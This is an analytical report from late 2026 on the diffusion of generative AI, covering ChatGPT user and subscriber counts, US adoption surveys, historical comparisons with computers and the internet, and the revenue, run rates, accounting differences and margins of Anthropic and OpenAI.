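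The pace doesn't seem to have lasted. Another 100 million users a month would have brought the total to about 1.4 billion by 2 December, but OpenAI was still reporting over 1.2 billion. Students returning in September might explain a short burst of growth, or OpenAI may have counted slightly different things in August and September.

### How many people pay

OpenAI told investors on 10 November that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that this was slightly more than in the second quarter. In early December, ynet (2026) reported OpenAI's figure as nearly 100 million and IT之家 as over 100 million, so it is best treated as approximate.

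The paying share has risen since 2025, though the first two rows here rely on press estimates:

| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 15.5 million | 300 million | 5.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% |
| November 2026 | 100 million | 1.18 billion | 8.5% |

The February figure combines 50 million consumer subscribers with 9 million business users. OpenAI's latest total also includes both groups, but Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. The number of paying users rose by a factor of about 1.7, though comparing the latest total with the 50 million consumer subscribers alone would make it look as if the number had doubled.

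That is still a factor of about 2.1 a year, compared with about 1.5 for weekly users over the same months. Faster growth in paying users is some evidence of deeper use, because people have a reason to subscribe when the free version is no longer enough. It is weaker evidence for business accounts, since an employer can pay for seats that nobody uses. More than a billion people still pay nothing, and the user count doesn't measure how much they would miss ChatGPT if it disappeared.

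### What Americans report

Surveys of people cover all chatbots and don't depend on any developer's own count. Since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in each quarterly round. The latest results come from May 2026. The adoption rates below are from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and its companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The other rows are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

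| Measure | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2026 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 1.2 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 1.2 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 1.2 |
| Share of work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 1.3 |
| Share of work hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.2 |

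All of these grew more slowly than the share of firms using AI in the BTOS, which rose by a factor of about 1.5 in a year. This is partly because adults started from a higher level. The steepness k, which adjusts for the starting level, is about 0.4 a year for adults and 0.5 or 0.6 in most of the surveys of firms.

Growth in use at work has accelerated, from 1.8 percentage points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1 points over the following year. The sampling error on a one-year change is roughly two points, so chance can't explain the difference. The series also casts doubt on the fall that Hartley's survey found in the summer of 2025, because it shows use at work rising from 35.1% in the second quarter to 37.4% in the third and 40.7% in the fourth.

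The level of AI use is less certain than the trend. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruits the respondents from a panel of volunteers for online surveys, who may be unusually comfortable with technology. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official employment data, but, as with the BTOS, weighting can't correct for enthusiasm.

Other surveys give widely different figures for how many workers use AI. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, 50% used AI at work but only 28% used it at least a few times a week, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that about one in five workers used AI at work, roughly half the share Bick and colleagues found that quarter.

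Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* (2026) uses a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling postal addresses, which reduces the bias that comes from letting people volunteer. The share in its title is lower than the roughly three quarters implied by the figures from Bick and colleagues, so their 45.2% may be too high. If that bias is constant, it would affect their growth rates much less.

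### Where the new users live

OpenAI's count of weekly users worldwide has grown much faster than use in the United States. In late 2024, 19% of working-age Americans had used ChatGPT in the previous week (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). OpenAI was then reporting 300 million weekly users worldwide. Even if all of them had been of working age, they would have made up only about 6% of the world's working-age population, less than a third of the American rate.

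Most of the growth since then must have come from outside the United States, because ChatGPT has added about 900 million weekly users and the US has only about 340 million people.

ChatGPT reached about 15% of the world's population in under four years, far less than the 45-year average lag that Comin and Hobijn found for earlier technologies. However, this mainly shows how quickly access to AI can spread.

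### Computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on the ones the US government had asked about computers since 1984, to compare the technologies. They count years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. They chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. An earlier start for the personal computer, such as 1977, would make its adoption look even slower.

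Generative AI took about three and a half years to pass 60% of Americans. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%, and the personal computer took about 22 years to reach 70%. At work, 45% of employees now use generative AI, compared with 25% who used a computer three years after the IBM PC's release.

Bick and colleagues also raised their estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39.6% in their original paper to 45% in the version published in *Management Science* as *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They originally found that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the computer, but concluded in the journal version that it had spread faster. Comparing the old 39.6% with the latest 61.8% would overstate the growth.

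Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison on the grounds of price and hours of use. Bick and colleagues had already raised the point about price. They think low cost is a likely reason for AI's large lead over computers outside work, where 34% of adults used AI after two years and 5% used a computer after three. They add that equal adoption at work need not mean equal benefits, but that AI's low cost may help it spread faster.

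There is no reason to adjust for AI's low price when forecasting how soon people will have AI, because the low price is a real advantage. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right to adjust for it if the forecast is about how much AI will change the economy. An employer who paid thousands of dollars for a computer in 1984 must have expected it to do a lot of work, whereas someone can start using a free chatbot out of mild curiosity.

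### What the data on hours show

The objection about hours is harder to settle, because the government's early surveys asked only whether people used a computer. But it is possible to work out how much use would have put computers level with AI. People now use generative AI in 6.3% of American work hours. If a quarter of workers used computers in 1984, each would have had to spend about a quarter of their working time on one to reach the same total:

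6.3% / 25% ≈ 25%

That is ten hours in a 40-hour week. A secretary with a word processor could easily have exceeded it, though a manager who occasionally checked a spreadsheet would not have. If the average was 20 hours, computers at that age accounted for twice as much working time as AI does now. So Narayanan and Kapoor could well be right about work, even though AI has more users. They are less likely to be right about use at home, where each computer user would have needed to spend almost seven times as long as an AI user to make up for there being fewer of them.

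The 1984 figure may overstate personal computer use, because the question covered any computer, including terminals connected to older mainframes. The hours of AI use may also be too low if people leave agents to work unattended. Correcting for both would raise AI use relative to personal computer use, but probably not by much if office workers in 1984 spent most of the day at their screens.

The 6.3% is a rough estimate. Respondents say whether they used AI on one workday, several or all of them, and then choose a range for the time per day, such as 15 minutes to an hour or one to four hours. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) show in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* that the 2025 answers were compatible with anything from 2.0% to 8.1% of all work hours. The questions give a better idea of the trend, provided people interpret them the same way each time.

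The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the data support this only weakly. Among workers who had used AI in the past week, the average share of working time spent on it rose from 14.5% to 16.1%, or from 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. These averages come from dividing the share of all working hours spent using AI by the share of workers who had used it in the past week. More than three quarters of the growth in total hours of AI use came from additional users. But new users may be less keen than early ones, which would lower the average and hide some of the increase in use among people who started earlier.

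If the share of work hours in which people use AI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach a quarter in about 2032. That is slow compared with the growth of AI revenue, but fast for a change in how people spend their working day. The fast-transformation view can be right only if this growth speeds up considerably or agents do most of the work unsupervised.

Workers' estimates of how much longer the same work would have taken without AI imply that an hour spent using it saves about 20 minutes. The total saving rose by about 0.6 percentage points in under two years, which would add roughly 0.3 points a year to productivity if workers turned all the saved time into extra output. Most executives in *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect on sales per employee, which suggests that workers use much of the saved time for other things or overestimate how much they save.

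### What people use AI for

People first came to ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and code, according to Fry. Over the past year they have also begun asking about people, places, products, money and health, often needing up-to-date answers. Fry says ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* says OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and cites an older outside estimate of 12%. People can ask ChatGPT for restaurants instead of searching for them, and this kind of use can grow a great deal with little effect on how the economy produces things.

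At work, Americans more often use AI to generate ideas, summarise or translate information, and do administrative tasks than to write code, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of the people who used AI for work, 24% had used it every day in the past week and 30% had not used it at all that week.

Office and administrative workers are less likely than programmers to use generative AI, but those who use it spend about as much of their time on it. In 2025, Bick and colleagues found that 27% of office and administrative workers used it, for an average of 18% of their hours. In computing and mathematical jobs, 64% of workers used it, for 17% of their hours. This slightly supports the fast-transformation view, because it suggests that chatbots can become a regular part of work outside software. But time spent doesn't measure how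 much an employer would pay for the result, and a programmer's agent may use far more computing power in an hour than a clerk's chatbot.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they regularly did with AI. In over 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of individual tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%.

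Some researchers prefer to ask workers directly rather than analyse the conversations that chatbot companies store. A company usually doesn't know the user's occupation, and its classifiers tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that belong to many jobs. For example, a lawyer and a landlord might both ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph.

Some of the gaps between what AI could do and what people use it for fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory well. A summary of the paper on Equitable Growth's website reports that only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a common measure of which jobs AI can help with predicts 61%. Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this sort of work. Workers in some other occupations use AI at roughly twice the predicted rates, including about 71% of special education teachers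 and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. Workers seem to find uses for AI when they have some freedom over how they do their jobs.

Differences between occupations explain little about who uses AI. In most occupations, some workers use it for many tasks while colleagues doing similar work don't use it at all, and age, education and sex account for little of the difference. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI takes effort to learn and then becomes more useful, but people who are keen on AI may simply have started earlier. If experience does cause deeper use, the hundreds of millions of people who took up chatbots in the past year should use them more over the next few years, even if the models stop improving.

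## What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and how fast it grows

If people and firms are using AI more deeply, many of them should also be paying more for it. Anthropic first published its accounts on 26 October 2026, in an S-1, the prospectus a company files before listing its shares in the United States. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express (2026), so it grew by a factor of 9.4 and then 11.9. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

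OpenAI has not published accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from journalists whose sources have seen what the company tells investors. One widely reported figure from September 2026 was about $20 billion too high.

### Audited years and unaudited quarters

US securities rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Small companies and some new ones need only two audited years, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) claims neither exemption, so its accounts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 must all be audited. The rules don't require an audit of quarterly accounts, so it is safest to treat the 2026 figures as unaudited. The run rates are even less certain, because no outside party has verified them.

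The first version of the prospectus left the third-quarter results blank. Some readers suspected that Anthropic was hiding a bad quarter, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts. The company did say that third-quarter revenue was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, from which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated about $16.9 billion.

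Anthropic gave the missing figure, $16.956 billion, a week later. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that under the regulator's rules the June accounts would have gone out of date on 13 November, so the company needed the September figures to list after that date.

### Run rate and revenue in 2025

Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 was almost twice the $4.585 billion it booked that year. The size of such a gap depends on how fast a company is growing. If its run rate grows steadily by a factor of F over a year and ends at R, the revenue it books that year is

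B = R × (1 − 1/F) / ln F

A company whose run rate doubles in a year books revenue equal to 72% of its year-end run rate, compared with 40% for one whose run rate grows ninefold. Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in 2025, so the formula puts its revenue for the year at $3.6 billion, about $1 billion less than it booked.

Most of the difference comes from faster growth early in the year. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion in December 2024 to $2 billion in March and $3 billion in May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025), and had reached $5 billion by August. A smooth curve through those points gives revenue of $4.0 billion to $4.3 billion for the year, depending on the exact date in August. Each run rate is based on revenue from the weeks before its date, when the company was a little smaller, so the curve should be somewhat low. The accounts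 therefore support the run rates Anthropic announced before anyone outside could check them.

### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and then grew by less than half. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 in this table come from subtracting the other quarters from published totals:

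| Quarter | Revenue | Added since previous quarter | Growth | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | – | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.04 billion | $0.66 billion | 48% | 4.7 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.69 billion | 132% | 29 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.83 billion | 145% | 36 |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

At the second quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue would double every ten weeks, compared with every five and a half months at the third quarter's pace. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second, which Cape Fear Advisors describes as a first for the company.

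Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that the company is approaching a ceiling, because a similar slowdown at the end of 2025 didn't last. Anthropic earned about $197 million in the last quarter of 2024, which implies average growth of about 91% a quarter until the third quarter of 2025. The growth rate then fell by nearly half in the fourth quarter, to almost exactly the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026. The next two quarters had the fastest growth in the table.

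Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that money back raises the quarter's growth from 47% to 52%, still far below the earlier 145%. This adjustment probably overstates the effect of lower prices, because some customers would have used the models less at the old prices.

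The slowdown seems to have been mostly in usage fees. According to Observer, these made up 83% of revenue in the first half of the year but 79% over the first nine months, which implies a share of about 75% in the third quarter. If their share was 83% in the second quarter, usage fees grew by about a third in the third quarter, while the rest of the company's revenue, mainly subscriptions, more than doubled.

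Holidays and competition may both have contributed. Thezvi mentions claims that summer reduces use, but also thinks that Anthropic had a poor few months compared with its competitors. Users disliked several of its models, some worried about how long it kept data from another, and OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive. A seasonal dip should reverse by itself, but Anthropic would have to win back any customers who had left for a better model.

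Run rates help show when the slowdown happened. In the next table, the figures up to the end of 2025 come from InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, except the August 2025 figure, which is from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). The May 2026 figure is from Fortune (2026), the July figure from You and Bye, and the last two from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

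| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Annual growth factor since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | – |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | about 12 |
| August 2025 | $5 billion | 11 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 6 |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | about 53 |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 7 |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.7 |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 4.8 |

Growth almost stopped in August and September, when the run rate rose by only $6 billion in total. The slowdown does not show in the quarterly accounts, because the rapid growth of May, June and July was bound to put third-quarter revenue well above second-quarter revenue. In October the run rate rose by $10 billion. That fits the seasonal explanation, and thezvi had expected a recovery in the fourth quarter, but it would take several more months like October to show that the summer was an exception.

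Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.3 in the first quarter of 2026, and its run rate slightly more than tripled. InterCapital writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that the business had grown "80-fold" in that quarter alone. He was almost certainly giving an annualised pace, since tripling every quarter for a year would multiply a business by 3^4, or 81.

### OpenAI's stops and starts

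OpenAI is the older business and has grown more slowly than Anthropic, from a larger base. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI’s first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025). Revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $13 billion, 3.5 times the 2024 figure.

OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and among business customers, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*. The company had already missed its 2025 revenue target for ChatGPT, as Google's Gemini chatbot took some of the market.

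OpenAI's growth recovered in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the figure to one anonymous person who knew what the company had told investors on 10 November. Growth of 50% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 5 in a year. Most of the slow growth must have come before the summer, because the reported totals imply that revenue rose only from roughly $5.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual factor of about 1.6.

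The recovery then stalled. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September and about $50 billion at the end of November. Rounding could hide some growth. A rise from $48 billion to $51 billion would fit both figures, but even then revenue would be growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, much more slowly than in the summer.

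now Finance's *AI丨OpenAI第四季年化收入據報未達標* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter, which people familiar with the matter blamed on a lukewarm reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. The shortfall implies that OpenAI had planned for a run rate of around $62 billion. ChatGPT's announced user count stayed at about 1.2 billion from late September to early December, which makes the flat revenue figure more believable.

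FutureSearch forecast that OpenAI would end 2026 with a run rate of $63–68 billion. That now looks too high, since OpenAI's run rate would have to grow by at least 26% in December to reach the bottom of the range.

OpenAI's year as a whole has still gone better than planned. Its revenue target for 2026 was $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026). It has since told investors to expect $35 billion, and triple that in 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). OpenAI could meet the 2026 forecast without further growth, since three months at an annual rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion and take the year's total to roughly $35 billion.

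### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. In October the Financial Times reported that it was near $50 billion at the end of September, according to documents the newspaper had seen. The difference, roughly $20 billion, is more than OpenAI earned in all of 2025. Shares in several AI-related companies fell on the October news.

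The mistake began with an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so some investors tried to "gross up" OpenAI's figures to match Anthropic's method. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which summarises the Financial Times report, this produced an estimate of $40 billion for August. OpenAI later told investors that its revenue had grown by 70%. Investors applied that growth to the $40 billion, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains, and got

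$40 billion × 1.7 = $68 billion

which is close to the $70 billion that the press reported.

The calculation has two errors. It applies a growth rate measured on OpenAI's own accounts to a starting figure adjusted for comparison with Anthropic's. It also starts in August, although OpenAI has since said that the increase of more than 70% occurred over the whole third quarter. The August estimate already included much of that growth, so the investors counted part of it twice. Working backwards from $50 billion gives OpenAI a run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June.

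Someone familiar with the matter gave CNBC a different explanation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). This person said the earlier figure, which CNBC had given as $68 billion, counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. If so, $68 billion and $50 billion could both be accurate measures of the same business. But the investors' multiplication gives exactly $68 billion without any information about partners' sales in September, so it seems the likelier origin of the figure.

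OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. If its run rate grew steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over the third quarter, it would have booked about $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion it reported to investors. Had the run rate grown from $41 billion to $70 billion, revenue would have been about $13.6 billion. The higher figure could still be right under Anthropic's accounting method, since the $10 billion presumably follows OpenAI's own.

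### Two ways of counting the same sale

Many businesses buy AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already have an account there. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while a developer that counts only its own share would book $70 of revenue, though both would be left with $70.

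Anthropic's method makes a big difference because it sells so much through cloud partners. They brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The fees Anthropic paid to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025, when they can't have been more than $120 million.

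Subtracting about $2.8 billion of fees reduces Anthropic's half-year revenue by 17%, from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion. If the same proportion applied later in the year, its third-quarter revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to about $14 billion, and its October run rate from $81 billion to about $67 billion. Both figures would still be well above OpenAI's.

Sources disagree, however, about how OpenAI counts revenue from sales through outside cloud companies. You and Bye write that it books the share it receives from the cloud provider. Asianet Newsable says it leaves these sales out of its main calculation. Removing all such sales from Anthropic's accounts would leave about $8.8 billion for the third quarter, less than OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic is probably the larger company by revenue, but the ranking depends on accounting details that OpenAI has not made public.

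The choice of accounting method affects growth much less than it affects reported revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, or 12 to 13 times after subtracting partners' fees. If each company used the same method throughout, accounting differences also can't explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter or why OpenAI's run rate stayed flat in the autumn.

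Counting the full price is arguably better for measuring diffusion, because it shows what customers are willing to pay for AI. On that view, OpenAI's revenue is misleading because it understates how much customers spend on its models. But whichever method is better, adding the two companies' figures mixes both. A combined run rate of $131 billion includes the cloud companies' fees on Anthropic's sales but not on OpenAI's.

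Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

### Comparison with earlier companies

You and Bye concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's had risen from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months.

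Anthropic's booked revenue is also growing exceptionally fast. Even if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, the company will book about $50 billion in 2026, around 11 times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI had earlier found no company that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within three years. Anthropic's run rate passed $10 billion around the start of 2026. It would reach $100 billion by the end of December if it kept growing at October's pace, or by about March 2027 if it grew by 5% a month.

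Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense, so You and Bye also added the two together. The first three rows of this table are theirs, and the last adds what the companies have disclosed since:

| Period | Combined run rate | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 |
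| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $131 billion | about 3 |

The last row assumes that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of October, as it was a month earlier and a month later. The factor could be from 2.4 to 3.5, because the exact dates of the August figures are uncertain and the $40 billion for OpenAI seems to be the investors' grossed-up estimate. Even the top of that range is less than half the pace of the first seven months. It is also below the factor of 4.1 in the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, though a few months is too short to show that the trend has broken.

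You and Bye had already noticed signs that growth was slowing. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, but then took around four months to double again. They warned against reading much into this because the dates and amounts in the underlying reports were too uncertain. Later, more reliable figures from Anthropic's prospectus confirm that its growth slowed over the summer.

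The surge may have been the one-off effect of a better product. You and Bye compare it with the arrival of ChatGPT, which took OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to a factor of 3 in 2024. Coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's two fastest-growing quarters came immediately afterwards. If that explanation is right, growth would return to the pace of early 2026 only with another such advance, such as agents that could take over large amounts of office work outside programming.

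## Whether fast revenue growth shows fast diffusion

Revenue has an advantage over surveys as a measure of diffusion. A manager can report using AI after a single experiment, but a firm that pays a large bill every month presumably finds AI useful. A customer who gives a model ten times as much work also usually pays more. The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore reflect increasingly heavy use that surveys have missed.

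Firms sometimes pay for things that disappoint them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" at companies' AI bills, and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Payments therefore show what buyers expected to gain, which may be more than they actually gained. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use and can stop at short notice, and that revenue kept rising after the June report, so if many disappointed firms cut back, spending by other customers more than made up for it.

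Some of Anthropic's growth came from winning business that might have gone to OpenAI. Its quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's almost tripled. Their combined quarterly revenue grew from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion, a factor of 5.6, and the remaining factor of 2.2 in Anthropic's growth came from its rising share of that total. The share of American firms using AI grew by a factor of about 1.5, so spending per adopter would have risen roughly 3.8-fold. This estimate is rough because the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers, but it suggests that use per firm is growing much faster than the number of firms using AI.

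### Who pays Anthropic

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, and these customers include over half of the Fortune 500. But $100,000 is a small amount for companies of that size. A firm with 50,000 employees would reach it by spending $2 per employee a year.

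Five customers paid Anthropic roughly $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each and about a quarter of its revenue. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) notes that none of them accounted for more than 10% of revenue, whereas the two largest customers in 2025 each accounted for 12%. Anthropic therefore depends less on any single customer than it did in 2025, though its largest accounts are now much larger.

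Few companies could spend that much on their own employees' use of AI. The five spend an average of about $2.2 billion a year each. The top 10% of firms on Ramp spend $611 per employee a month, and at that rate a company would need about 300,000 employees to spend $2.2 billion a year. The five are probably technology companies that build Claude into products they sell, or whose programmers use it very heavily. Anthropic has not named them, so this is an inference from the size of their bills.

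### Growth from existing customers

Net revenue retention measures how much a company's existing customers have changed their spending. It is

revenue now from last year's customers / revenue last year from the same customers

Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers don't count at all. In this invented example, the company has a retention rate of 900%, the same as Anthropic's:

| Customer | Last year | This year |
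|---|---|---|
| Coding-tool company | $60 | $820 |
| Bank | $30 | $80 |
| Retailer | $10 | $0 |
| **Existing customers** | **$100** | **$900** |
| Insurer (new) | – | $400 |
| **All customers** | **$100** | **$1,300** |

One customer accounts for nearly all the growth, while the bank less than triples its spending and the retailer gives up. Revenue can therefore grow at a rate of 900% even when a typical customer's spending grows quite slowly.

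Total revenue in the example grows 13-fold, about as much as Anthropic's did between the year to September 2025 and the year to September 2026. If Anthropic calculates retention over the same periods, existing customers supplied about two thirds of the increase. In June, the research company PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%, but the actual figure was far higher.

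Part of the 900% may come from timing. If the measure compares full years, a customer who signed up two months before the end of the first year and then spent the same amount every month would appear to increase its spending sixfold. Retention also rises when a customer's own business grows. If a company that sells a coding tool built on Claude doubles its users, its payments to Anthropic may double too, even if each programmer uses the tool no more than before. The measure would then count adoption by new users as increased spending by an existing customer.

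Financial Express reports a less ambiguous sign of deeper use. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers spending more than $100,000 used both Claude Platform, which lets them build Claude into their own software, and at least one of Anthropic's own applications, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025.

### How much comes from software and AI companies

Claude Code had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. If Anthropic's total run rate grew steadily between December and May, it was around $15 billion in February, and Claude Code made up about a sixth of it. Software development's share was at least that large, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools and through ordinary subscriptions. The share may have changed a lot since then, because Anthropic's revenue has grown about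 fivefold.

Heavy spending by programmers does show diffusion, but in an occupation where AI has been unusually easy to adopt. Spending by other AI companies is harder to interpret. A start-up that sells an AI legal assistant may pay Anthropic with investors' money long before its revenue from lawyers covers the bill. If the start-up fails, Anthropic's past revenue will have overstated lawyers' demand for AI.

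Some developers also buy access to Claude to train competing models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation but gave no further detail in its amended filing on how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Some of that revenue may fall within the 5% to 7% that Anthropic attributes to customers who broke its usage policies. Distillation can add a lot of revenue even if no firm or person uses the answers for work.

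### Whether customers cover the costs

Revenue is weaker evidence of lasting demand if a developer can win it only by selling at a loss. The two companies are in very different positions:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | –$10.1 billion | –150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | –$10.9 billion | –109% |
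| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | about $2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | about $2.5 billion | 15% |

The OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and the Anthropic margins from Nolan. Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges, and OpenAI may adjust its figures differently. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

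A developer can lose money overall while charging customers more than it costs to serve them, because it also pays to train future models. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The nine-month accounts imply about $1.70 for the third quarter. Since the computing bill covers training as well as serving customers, Anthropic's customers now pay well over the cost of the computing they use.

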